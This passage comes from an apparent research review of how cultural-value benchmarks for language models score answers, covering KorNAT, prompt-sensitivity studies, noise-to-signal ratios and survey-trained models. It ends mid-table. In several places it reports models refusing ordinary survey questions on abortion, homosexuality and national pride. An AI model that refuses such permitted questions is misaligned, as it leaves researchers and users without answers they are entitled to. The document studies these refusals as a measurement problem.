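Liu and colleagues measure how well the average of all countries' answers fits each country, which is a useful baseline for judging a model. The model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.895 for Chile, its second-highest score, but the worldwide average fitted Chile better. The model did worse than this average for most countries, especially developing ones such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya.

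A distribution score also requires a distribution from the model. Researchers can read off the probabilities the model assigns to each option, ask the same question many times, or have the model write percentages. Liu and colleagues chose written percentages because earlier work had found them the most accurate. But written percentages test how well a model predicts survey results rather than how it behaves, and a model that predicts Egypt's results correctly may still give every Egyptian user the same answer.

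### KorNAT's scores

Lee and colleagues had good reasons for avoiding a single answer key. They argue that questions of social value have no definitive answer, and that a majority vote discards the information in the other responses. They surveyed 6,174 people so that a few AI researchers would not decide what Koreans think, and collected an average of 219 responses to each of about 4,000 questions. They then gave extra weight to under-represented groups, such as people aged 60 and over, who were 11.5 percent of respondents but 20 percent of the population.

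The scoring rule loses much of this detail. The highest attainable score is 0.450, which a model can reach only by giving the most popular answer to every question. Lee and colleagues describe a score above 0.5 as alignment with the majority of Koreans, but no model could reach that under the original rule. They therefore added a version that merges "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", which raises the maximum to 0.626. Merging still favours the majority answer. In the example with five options, a model that always agrees would now score 0.65 and one that reproduces the human spread of answers would score 0.485, a wider gap than before.

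A third version gives "neutral" full credit and every other answer none when neither side has more than half of the responses. If 48 percent agree, 46 percent disagree and 6 percent are neutral, the model earns credit only for the answer that the fewest people gave. This may be a sensible rule for a chatbot that should stay out of controversies, but it no longer measures whether the model's views resemble those of Koreans.

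The versions rank the models quite differently. The table shows three of the seven models that Lee and colleagues tested.

| | Original rule | Merged options | "Neutral" on divided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attainable score | 0.450 | 0.626 | 0.625 |
| Always "neutral" | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.388 |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.331 | 0.532 | 0.302 |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 0.303 | 0.513 | 0.312 |
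| HyperCLOVA X (Naver, South Korea) | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.414 |

HyperCLOVA X, trained on a large amount of Korean text, ranked second from last under the first two rules. Under the third, it ranked first and was the only model to score better than always answering neutrally. A company in Seoul could cite the same benchmark to justify choosing either the American or the Korean model. Lee and colleagues also excluded refusals, which complicates the comparison further because GPT-4 declined to answer about 14 percent of the value questions and Claude-1 about 12 percent.

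To check the metric, the researchers showed Korean respondents answers and reasoning from PaLM-2 and Llama-2, the models with the highest and lowest scores after merging. On 94 of 100 questions, more than half of the respondents preferred PaLM-2. This is decent evidence that the score tracks what most people prefer, although part of the preference may be due to Llama-2 being much weaker on Korean facts and perhaps reasoning less well. But the check is another majority vote, so it cannot measure how well the models serve people who hold minority views.

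Johnson, Reddick and Smith (2025), in *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark*, plan to use the same rule in a benchmark for Black adults in the United States, because a national benchmark would represent them badly. White Americans would no longer outvote them, but the most common answer among all Black respondents would still score highest. African immigrants or Black Muslims who usually answer differently would be outvoted in the same way, on a smaller scale. The researchers plan to sample by origin, faith, region and other traits, so they could report results for each group.

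### Groups inside a country

To see what happens to such groups, suppose 70 percent of a country's people are northerners and 30 percent southerners, and a survey asks whether a guest should refuse food the first time a host offers it. Ninety percent of northerners say yes and 80 percent of southerners say no. Nationally, 69 percent say yes (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2), so the correct answer in the national key is yes. If a southern user asks and the model says no, its answer matches that of most southerners but counts as wrong under the national key. KorNAT's rule would give the model 0.31, compared with 0.69 for yes.

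Comparing distributions is of limited help, because a model can match the national distribution while getting the groups within it wrong. A model that answers yes to every user 69 percent of the time has a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0 from the national distribution. So does a model that answers yes to 90 percent of northerners and 20 percent of southerners, the rates at which people in those groups answer yes themselves. A model that answers yes to 60 percent of northerners and 90 percent of southerners also has a distance of 0, although it reverses which group is more likely to answer yes.

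Real countries can be more divided than this. *Common to Whom?* (2026) introduces INDICA, a benchmark of everyday cultural knowledge in India, and reports that all regions agreed on only 39.4 percent of its questions. A single answer key for India would contradict at least one region's answer on each of the remaining questions.

The obvious remedy is to score each group separately, which makes the problem visible. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of Europe, compares the model's answer with each survey participant's, giving 1 for the same answer and 0 for the opposite end of the scale. It reports how far each group's average score is from the population's. In the guest example, a model that always says yes would score 0.69 overall, 0.90 among northerners and 0.20 among southerners.

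The method still cannot reward a model for showing a range of views, because it keeps only the most common of the model's repeated answers. On a rating scale, the median human answer scores best. In the first example, "agree" would therefore score 0.74 and "strongly agree" 0.69.

Lee and colleagues also published scores by age and gender and found little variation. Under the original rule, PaLM-2 scored 0.312 for men in their twenties and 0.340 for men aged 60 and over, which is about 72 percent of the highest attainable score for each group. The model is therefore unlikely to fit one of these groups far worse overall. But averages over thousands of questions can hide sharp disagreement on a few dozen, and a breakdown by age and gender cannot show a divide between religions or regions.

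Scores for single questions also don't measure which views go together. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured such links by correlating the answers to every pair of questions, across respondents for the human data and across repeated sessions for the models. He then computed a distance between the human and model correlations.

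One model from Mistral came about as close to American average answers as one Western country comes to another. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, while the distances between the human populations Libovický compared ran from 0.64 to 0.95. The model's answers were linked far more rigidly than people's are. A researcher who used it to simulate American voters would get plausible totals for each question, but the individual voters would have implausible combinations of answers. Libovický tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

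### What to tell one user

Even a perfect match to the distribution of answers in the right group does not determine what a model should tell one person. If 80 percent of southerners would accept the food, a southern user who is not hungry may still want to know whether she can politely refuse. Choosing an answer at random in proportion to the survey would be absurd, and repeating the majority's view would not answer her question.

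*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) presents a benchmark of scenes in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. In one, an Indian host expects guests to wait for him before eating, but a guest wants to start while the food is hot. In each scene, the model must either follow the custom or allow the preference. The researchers set no right answer, and compared the models' choices with those of people in five countries.

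Llama allowed the preference most often, while Mistral nearly always chose the custom, even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore it. Human participants disagreed most about scenes from their own culture, perhaps because insiders know how flexible a custom is. Models could match the majority's choice, which is all an accuracy score would measure, but their correlation with the spread and uncertainty of human responses was at best 0.24.

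Borah and colleagues had GPT-4o write the preferences. Their choice between two options also excludes tactful advice, such as asking the host whether to start. A better answer for an individual would probably say what most people do, mention that some do otherwise, and take that person's own wishes into account, but none of the formulas above can score such an answer.

### When one answer is right

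These objections do not apply to every cultural question. A single answer key is appropriate when anyone who gives a different answer is mistaken. *KorNAT* includes about 6,000 questions drawn from Korean textbooks and school-equivalency exams, and Lee and colleagues score them by plain accuracy. One question is about the meaning of a proverb that birds hear what is said by day and mice hear what is said by night. The proverb means that no secret lasts forever, and this would still be the correct answer if 30 percent of people in a survey thought otherwise. *BBQ*'s ambiguous scenes also have a single answer, because the text gives no evidence for any other.

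HyperCLOVA X did best on these questions, with 70.7 percent correct, although it scored low on values under the original rule. Averaging the two scores would hide both results. Benchmark designers also choose a pass mark. *KorNAT* uses 60 percent, the cut-off of the Korean exam, whereas Johnson and colleagues plan to require 70 percent, the standard of proficiency exams in Black history and culture at historically Black colleges and universities.

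*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) uses questions designed to have several right answers. It takes everyday questions about food, family and leisure from BLEnD, removes country names, and offers four options, each a valid answer from one of 12 cultures. It then measures how often a model picks each culture's option, adjusted for how often that option appears. With no hint about the user's location, six models picked British and American options a combined average of about 35 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent if all cultures had equal shares. They picked Ethiopian and northern Nigerian options 3 percent of the time each.

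This reveals a bias that no accuracy score could detect. But choosing equal shares as the target is a judgement, and it gives Assam, a single Indian state, the same weight as China. Weighting by population or by a product's expected users would change the measure of bias, and Ethiopia's 3 percent might look better or worse.

### Models as judges

All of these formulas need countable answers. When a model writes free text, researchers often use another language model to judge it. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 the modest task of deciding which option a tested model had meant when it replied in its own words. Rating harm leaves the judge much more discretion, and the rating may depend on which culture's standards it applies.

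*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) studies this in systems that generate images from written prompts. It has 10,709 prompts for scenes that look ordinary but have a documented harmful meaning in one of six world regions. In one, a man in a bright green cap poses beside his wife and her colleague. In part of East Asia, a green cap is a way of mocking a man whose wife has cheated on him. Another 2,648 prompts serve as controls because they describe harm anyone would recognise, such as a hooded figure pointing a gun at a shop clerk.

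The researchers had the model Qwen3.5-27B rate every prompt seven times on a scale from 0 to 10 for how strongly the scene showed a named type of harm. For six of the ratings, they told it to act as a cultural anthropologist of a particular region and gave it a paragraph about that region. For the seventh, they told it that it had no particular cultural background.

On the culture-specific prompts, the judge for the matching region gave an average score of 7.74, and the culture-blind judge gave 6.92. On the controls the difference was −0.02, so the regional instructions had not made the judge harsher in general. The difference was largest for types of harm that depend on local symbols, such as political, religious and hateful content, and slightly negative for fraud and self-harm.

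Jang and colleagues also tested whether the regional knowledge mattered or only the instruction to act as an expert. They kept the judge's role as an East Asian anthropologist but gave it the paragraph about Europe. Its average for East Asian prompts fell from 7.67 to 7.16, below the 7.45 of a judge with no regional paragraph, so the content of the paragraph matters. The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up, however. The right paragraph added only 0.22 points over no paragraph in this test, whereas the main experiment found a gap of 0.95 for East Asia.

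A change of wording can even reverse the gap. When the researchers told all the judges to consider coded meanings, and told the regional ones not to inflate their scores, the gap became −0.10. They argue that the hint about coded meanings helps the culture-blind judge find what it would otherwise miss. That is plausible, and it suggests a simple way to improve such a judge. The reversal also means that 0.82 depends on the prompts used and is not a stable measure of how much harm a culture-blind judge overlooks.

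Results with other judges are similarly mixed. Jang and colleagues repeated the East Asian comparison with eight other models as judges, and seven showed a clear gap of 0.40 to 0.82 points. For those seven, though, the regional instructions also raised the controls' scores by 0.13 to 0.34 points, so part of the gap may reflect general severity.

The deeper limitation is that every judge in the comparison is a prompted model. Native speakers confirmed that each culture-specific prompt was harmful in its region, which is more human checking than many benchmarks get. But they only answered yes or no, so there is no evidence that people in the region would rate the scenes closer to 7.74 than to 6.92. The benchmark also has no harmless scenes, so a judge that labelled every green cap as insulting would do well on it, and a moderation system built on that judge would block harmless pictures.

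A regional judge can also bring back the bias towards the majority answer. Twenty-six volunteers checked prompts for six regions. East Asia had four volunteers from China, three from Korea and none from Japan, and 71 percent of its prompts came from China. Some South American prompts treat images of folk saints such as Santa Muerte as signs of crime, although many of the saints' followers are law-abiding. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that this may repeat how police and the state view a minority religion, and they call the labels provisional.

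## Whether survey scores measure a stable property of the model

A model may answer a survey question differently when a researcher repeats it, rewords it or lists the options in reverse. A scoring formula doesn't account for this variation, so a score computed from one answer may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

### What goes into one answer

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot to rate how important God is in its life from 1 to 10, and it answers 4. The answer may depend partly on chance, because models usually draw each word at random from a weighted list, and the next run may produce a 6. It may also depend on the wording, since the model might have answered 7 if the prompt had called it "a typical person" instead of "a world citizen". The rest is the model's tendency, if any, to give low answers however the question is worded. Only that tendency could count as the model's values,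 and a researcher cannot tell how large it is from a single answer.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual benchmark for the reliability of questionnaires answered by people. Low reliability limits what a score can predict, because the score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. At a reliability of 0.40, the correlation can be at most √0.40 ≈ 0.63, even if the researcher measures the other quantity perfectly.

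Many studies reduce the randomness of a model's output by setting its temperature to 0. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that researchers still need repeat runs, because rounding in the computation and unannounced model updates can change the output. Setting the temperature to 0 also doesn't stop the wording of a question from affecting the answer.

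These choices can change a study's conclusion. Libovický found that the Mistral model's answers were close to American averages, with a mean squared difference of 0.022, when it drew its words at random. When it always took the most probable word, the difference rose to 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the two most distant countries in his comparison. His estimates became stable only after about 100 runs, whereas most earlier studies had used between 1 and 10.

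### Three assumptions

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests three assumptions behind survey studies of models. Stability means that closeness to a culture is a property of the model and does not depend on the test's format. Extrapolability means that closeness on a few issues predicts closeness on others. Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

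The tests covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, mostly at temperature 0 with three runs per question. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact numbers may not hold for current models.

The researchers tested stability with 180 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, using human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options or had the model reply with an option's full text instead of its number. Every model gave different answers to some questions. The format changes often had a larger effect than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on the four-point answer scale.

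This threshold is fairly low, because national averages lie close together and a model that switches to the next option moves by 0.33 on that question. But it is the right threshold for a study that names the country a model most resembles, since such a study relies on differences of about this size.

The second test of stability was a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters from the technology sector in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models then judged the letters. Khan and colleagues varied whether a model compared two letters or rated each separately, whether it gave reasons first, whether the scale had four, five or six points, and whether the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

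Of the 24 combinations of dimension and change, 14 had an effect significant at the 5 percent level. Asking for reasons had the largest effect, 0.77, on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but its effect on power distance (the acceptance of hierarchy) was only 0.015. Some of the changes could justify a different answer. People's judgements also shift when they have to justify them, and an applicant and a manager might reasonably like different letters. Changing the number of points on the scale gives the least reason for a different answer, and its effects stayed below 0.09.

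### Predicting one value from another

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's 24 questions as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions. They compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 when two groupings agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they are identical. The index was near 0 when they used few dimensions and rose above 0.8 as they added more.

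Some of that rise is automatic, since five of the six dimensions are bound to reproduce much of a grouping based on all six. Each model also answered for a different fifth of the countries, so differences between models are mixed with differences between countries. More importantly, the human data showed the same pattern. The result gives good reason not to infer a model's views on family from its views on work, but it does not show that models are less coherent than people.

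### Prompting for a country

To test steerability, the researchers had the models answer the 180 questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. The researchers then used software called DSPy to find a better prompt, searching with half the questions and testing on the other half. The ratio fell to 1.94, and to 1.38 for the best model, so a model's answers were still further from a country's, on average, than another country's answers were.

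The comparison probably favours the humans, because the model picks one option while another country's average can fall between options. If a country's average on a four-point question is 0.5, the nearest options are 0.33 and 0.67, so the model misses by at least 0.17. This disadvantage applied to both prompts, so it cannot explain the fall from 6.14 to 1.94. A large part of the original failure was due to the prompt.

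Later work also found that steering partly succeeds. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) measured how far five open models were from each country on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Telling Llama 3.3 that it was a citizen of the country cut its average distance from 2.22 to 0.97. For Llama 4, the best optimized prompt cut the distance from 2.82 to 0.82 on countries not used in the optimization. For Llama 3.3, none of the optimized prompts worked better than the plain sentence. The map also condenses ten answers into two coordinates, so errors on single questions can cancel out, unlike in Khan and colleagues' comparison of each answer.

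Newer models' answers still depend on how a prompt refers to the country. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave 101 questions to GPT-5.4 and three other models and measured how much closer each prompt brought the answers to a country's survey results. For GPT-5.4, the improvement was 0.007 when the user mentioned being from the country, 0.031 when the model had to answer as someone from there, and 0.073 when it had to predict what such a person would say. These are arguably different tasks, and a study that uses one of them should not report its result as the model's general cultural alignment.

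### A finding that a neutral option reversed

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality, placing Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones. The original test made the model choose between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pairing of 11 countries, once on a four-point scale with no neutral option and once on a five-point scale that included "no preference". The model favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale but chose "no preference" every time on the five-point scale.

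The second result does not prove that the model is impartial. A model trained to avoid offence could choose the neutral option and still lean one way in a task that requires a decision, such as whom to rescue first. But the earlier finding should now be qualified as holding when the model cannot decline to choose. A reader who saw only one of the two tests would misjudge how general the result was.

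### A ratio of noise to signal

Nguyen and Ahmad measured luck and wording separately. They gave 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, which they drew from data on 88 countries. Each question came with 30 versions of the instructions, combining a neutral, friendly or combative tone with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". They calculated three standard deviations for each question:

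- σ_seed is the spread of one model's answers over ten runs with the same prompt.
- σ_prompt is the spread of its answers over the 30 prompts.
- σ_culture is the spread of the different models' average answers.

A single answer can distinguish a model from the rest of the group only if the model's own answers vary less than the models differ from each other. The noise-to-signal ratio, (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture, compares a model's variation across seeds and prompts with the differences between models. If the ratio is above 1, the noise is larger than those differences. For Yi-6B and the question of how justifiable abortion is, on a scale from 1 to 10, the ratio is (1.48 + 1.37) / 1.46 = 1.95.

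| Model and question | σ_seed | σ_prompt | σ_culture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, abortion | 1.48 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, homosexuality | 0.48 | 0.49 | 2.16 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, homosexuality | 0 | 1.23 | 2.16 | 0.57 |
| AceGPT-7B, abortion | 4.12 | 3.97 | 1.46 | 5.56 |

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42 percent) and exceeded 2 in 14 of them. The median was 0.87. AceGPT had the highest ratio, 5.56, but this rests on only five usable answers from the repeated runs and nine from the 30 prompts. The median for each question ranged from 0 for the index of personal autonomy to 1.38 for abortion.

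Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. These positions are averages over ten descriptions of the respondent, so the shift is not just random variation that more runs would remove.

A model can have a low ratio and still change its answers often. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first one on 25 of the other 29 prompts, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the 12 models disagreed so much on that question.

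### Refusals as missing data

Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two models on the map. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion on all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained for Arabic, always refused the one about national pride. Recording these refusals as answers with no variation would make the models look perfectly reliable. The researchers instead left out the three model-question combinations, so they report 117 rather than 120.

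Filling in a missing answer with a guess is no better. When Nguyen and Ahmad assigned AceGPT the midpoint of the national pride scale as an illustration, this placed the model near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. Rewording a question can also hide the problem. They had earlier asked about "the role of God" to get around AceGPT's refusals, and that question had the highest ratio of the ten, with a maximum of 7.31. When they used the survey's own wording, the question's median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

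Refusals also concentrate on certain topics and languages. Attitudes to abortion and homosexuality help separate countries on the map, and developers often train models to be careful about these topics. Leaving those questions out therefore changes what a test measures. Wedgwood and colleagues obtained usable answers to 99.7 percent of questions from GPT-5.4 under one prompt but only 79 percent from Gemini 2.5 Flash under another, with Gemini's refusals most common in Arabic. Gemini's best improvement (0.075) was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's (0.073), but GPT-5.4 answered 96.7 percent of the questions under that prompt, so the two scores are not based on the same set of questions.

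### How far the criticism goes

The "signal" in Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio is the spread among the 12 models they chose, not a cultural difference. Suppose three models average 5, 6 and 7 on a question, a standard deviation of 1, and one of them has a combined noise of 1.5, so its ratio is 1.5. If the researchers add a fourth model that averages 1, the standard deviation rises to 2.6 and the first model's ratio falls to 0.57, even though that model hasn't changed. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is closer to Egypt or to Sweden would do better to compare the noise with the difference between those countries.

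Adding the two kinds of noise is also a deliberately strict choice. If they are independent, they combine as √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²), which is smaller than their sum. Yi-6B's ratio on abortion would still be 1.38, but Qwen2.5-7B's ratio on happiness would drop from 1.26 to 0.93. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, but it ran with random sampling throughout, so some of its sampling noise is counted twice.

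Above all, the ratio describes a single answer, and researchers can average many. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. For Yi-6B, averaging ten runs would reduce the error between runs from 1.48 to 0.47. Averaging 30 prompts would reduce the error between prompts from 1.37 to 0.25 if the prompts behaved like independent draws. The ratio would then be about 0.49 instead of 1.95. *Measured or Real?* (2026) found a similar gain on factual questions. For every model that did better than guessing, the reliability of a question's measured difficulty was at most 0.65 with one prompt format, but at least 0.85 with the average of 32 formats.

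Nine of the 12 models are small open models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Their median ratio was 1.05, compared with 0.46 for the three commercial models. However, size does not reliably predict the ratio, since GPT-4o-mini exceeded 1 on only two questions and GPT-4o did so on six.

Stability also depends on the type of question and the type of change to the prompt. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families and measured the share of prompt variants that produced a model's most common answer. The share was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for questions about values and opinions. For values and opinions, it was 0.888 when the prompt was paraphrased but 0.328 when the answer options were reordered. That steep drop is somewhat suspect, because a program that compared the letters of the chosen options instead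 of their content would also produce it. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording changed scores on a value questionnaire by 9.3 percent, but scores for decisions in described situations by only 2.5 percent. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) found that wording had a small effect compared with the kind of population the model was simulating.

The Western lean persists despite most of this. In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, friendly and combative tones on average moved models even further into the self-expressive half of the map. The five models in Eren and colleagues' study, with 20 to about 120 billion parameters, also clustered on the self-expressive side. Both studies used the same ten questions in English, so the test itself could have biased both results. But *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used Hofstede's questionnaire in 20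 languages and found that ten American and Chinese models fitted the United States best. This agreement between different questionnaires is better evidence of a Western lean than any single score.

### What the scores can support

Survey scores can support a broad claim about direction, such as that current models tend to give more self-expressive answers than most of the world's population, if the pattern holds across models, wordings and questionnaires. They can also show that a particular prompt moves answers towards a country's results. They are not precise enough to give an exact position on a map or to rank near-equals. Sukiennik and colleagues, for example, score each country by its distance from the world average divided by the models' error. The gap between the United States (1.99) and second-placed Germany (1.13) is probably real, but Japan (1.03), India and Spain (both 1.02) are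 effectively tied, especially as the study used one wording and three runs per prompt.

Rankings of models are just as unstable. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models, including GPT-5.2, a political questionnaire of 62 statements. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed four or five of the ten pairwise rankings, depending on the language and the political axis. Some of these models were nearly tied, which a buyer could not tell from the English ranking alone.

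A stable score may not measure what the survey was designed to measure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the differences between models' scores. This dimension partly reflected how readily a model claims to have inner experiences and how socially desirable its answers are. A model's rating of its own happiness, one of the ten questions behind the cultural map, may therefore reveal more about its willingness to claim feelings than about any culture.

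Several checks would catch most of the other problems. Researchers should repeat each question until the average settles, vary the wording and the order of the options, try the scale with and without a neutral option, and publish the spread with the score. They should count refusals by question and language, and compare two models only on questions that both answered. Nguyen and Ahmad would also exclude any question with a ratio above 1 from claims about culture. In their data, that removes a median of four of the ten questions per model. The map needs all ten, so many models would have no position on it.

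Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their design before they see any results, and that someone then try to overturn the finding by changing the set-up. This matters most for choices that look trivial, such as leaving out a "no preference" option, because few readers would think to ask whether a headline about the value of human lives depended on them.

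## What happens when models are trained or prompted toward a benchmark

An unreliable score does limited harm if it is only reported, but it matters more when developers use the benchmark to change a model. The benchmark's perspective can then influence the model in three ways. Developers can train the model on the benchmark's data, they can use its scores to reward the model or choose between versions of it, and they or their users can prompt the model to answer as a member of some group.

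Researchers have directly tested the effects of training and persona prompts. The evidence on rewards consists of one small experiment with survey answers and some studies of reward models, which grade outputs during training. The evidence on selection is indirect. It shows which model a given score would favour, but researchers have not studied how any developer decided which model to release.

The main worry about all three is homogenization, in which a model's answers shift toward a group's typical answer and differences within the group are lost.

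### Training on survey answers

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) trained models on the World Values Survey and measured how much of the disagreement among people the models preserved. Each model read a description of about 60 words covering a real respondent's age, gender, country, religion, trust in others, civic engagement and rough position on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. It then predicted that person's answer to a survey question. Training used 100,000 respondent-question pairs from 12 countries. The test used 10,000 pairs and six questions that were not in the training set.

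Ziaei measured disagreement by dispersion retention, σ_model / σ_human, which is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers. The ratio was computed for each question in each country and then averaged. A value of 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as the human answers, and 0 means the model gives the same answer for everyone in a country.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wasserstein-1 distance | Dispersion retention |
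|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 49.7 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B, trained on preference pairs | 57.9 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4 | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained to imitate answers | 52.9 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on preference pairs | 53.0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The survey-trained Tulu, an open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, was the most accurate of the 16 models in the study. But always giving each question's most common answer, regardless of the respondent, would be right 52.6 percent of the time. Always giving the most common answer in the respondent's country would be right 63.2 percent of the time, although that figure is inflated because it is calculated from the test answers themselves. Both strategies have a dispersion retention of 0.

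Training brought both models' answers closer to the human distributions, as measured by Wasserstein distance. The answers moved toward the human average but also became less spread out. The trained Tulu is therefore better for estimating a country's rough average but worse for measuring how divided the country is.

The loss varied widely by country. The trained Tulu kept 70 to 87 percent of the spread in Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, but only 28 percent in Indonesia, 16 percent in Ethiopia and 11 percent in Nigeria. Accuracy does not reflect this loss. The model got 60.9 percent of the Nigerian answers and 68.2 percent of the Indonesian ones right, compared with 53.1 percent of the American ones, so Nigeria and Indonesia would appear to be successes in a report of accuracy by country.

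Some narrowing is unavoidable because two people with the same 60-word description may answer differently, but a model that makes its best guess must give them the same answer. In symbols, Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)], where Y is the answer and X the description, and best guesses reproduce only the first term. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser would retain about 0.31 of the spread on average, so the overall figure of 0.50 is less alarming than it looks. But Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya fell below the ideal guesser's level, meaning that the model's answers missed differences the descriptions did support.

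Most of the narrowing also happened before the model was trained on any survey. The base Llama 3.1 70B, trained only to continue text, had a retention of 1.22, with no gap between WEIRD countries and the rest. Training it to follow instructions cut retention to 0.59 and opened a gap, with 0.81 for WEIRD countries and 0.43 for the others. After the later training stages and the survey data, the figures were 0.76 and 0.33. The Qwen model shows almost no such gap, so the gap also depends on the starting model.

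However, the raw model was less accurate, with an average error of 1.12 scale points compared with 0.93 after instruction training. Random answers would also look varied, and variation is useful only if the predictions differ for the right respondents. The simplest way to restore variation does not ensure this. Ziaei sent 5 percent of the queries to the untrained Qwen instead of Tulu, but chose the respondents at random. On a held-out part of the test, this raised retention from 0.51 to 0.62 overall and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria. Raising the sampling temperature to 1 changed only 3.7 percent of Tulu's predictions and moved retention from 0.50 to 0.51.

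One test question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The trained Tulu answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o did the same. The average human answer was 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. This narrowing is a serious error when the model is supposed to simulate an opinion poll, because it hides a problem that a campaign against domestic violence would need to know about. But 1 is the right answer when the model is advising a user, and a developer who restored the human spread in a chatbot would make the chatbot worse.

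The figures for individual countries are based on only six questions from one survey, all asked in English. The general pattern of accuracy rising as spread falls held for both model families.

### Effects on other groups and other abilities

Training on one group's answers can also change the answers a model gives for everyone else. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tested this with 63 demographic groups from China, Slovakia and the United States. The researchers picked the five groups, all American, that the Polish model Bielik matched worst on how important God is in their lives. The researchers then trained Bielik for 14 minutes on 1,180 examples, each giving one of these groups' most common answer to a survey question unrelated to religion.

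On the question about God, the distance between the model's answers and human answers fell by an average of 16.8 percent for the five groups and 10.4 percent for the Slovak groups, but rose by an average of 50.2 percent for the Chinese groups. The training had generally moved the model's answers up the scale. This brought them closer to the answers of Slovaks, whose average is close to the American one, but further from those of Chinese respondents, more than half of whom had chosen the lowest rating. The five groups that the model matched worst were now all older Chinese people.

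Averaged across the 58 groups outside the training set, the change was not statistically significant, because improvements and losses partly cancelled out. The same method failed with Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model. Training on five Chinese groups made the fit worse for four of them, and the fit improved for the American groups instead. The models differ in size and earlier training, so the results don't show why the method worked on only one of them. The study also measured success on a single question.

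Training on cultural survey data may also reduce a model's factual knowledge. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each of ten cultures, using World Values Survey data. They tested the adapted models on MMLU, the 57-subject exam. The average score of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 45.4 to 42.8, and that of the base version from 35.1 to 33.6. The paper's text describes the instruction-tuned model as improving, but its table shows the fall.

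The scores behind these averages vary surprisingly widely. With the base model, the adapter for the United States scored 23.0 and the one for Bangladesh 48.7. Training on a few hundred opinions about family and religion is unlikely to change a model's knowledge of science that much. The difference more likely comes from the models' ability to answer in the required form. Google's Gemma scored about 8 after training on etiquette stories alone, far below the 25 or so expected from guessing among four options. It had probably stopped producing usable answers, and Adilazuarda and colleagues also suspect weaker instruction-following. The finding is better described as interference with the models' ability to take the exam than as proof that they forgot facts.

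The study's more useful result comes from comparing training data. Survey items give a rating without describing a situation, so the researchers also trained adapters on survey data combined with the stories and norms from NormAd. They then tested whether each culture's adapter was the best one for judging offensive language from that culture. With survey data alone it often was not, which suggests that the adapters had learned little that was specific to a culture. The table compares the two training sets for three instruction-tuned models.

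| Model | Distinctiveness, survey only | Distinctiveness, with NormAd | MMLU, survey only | MMLU, with NormAd |
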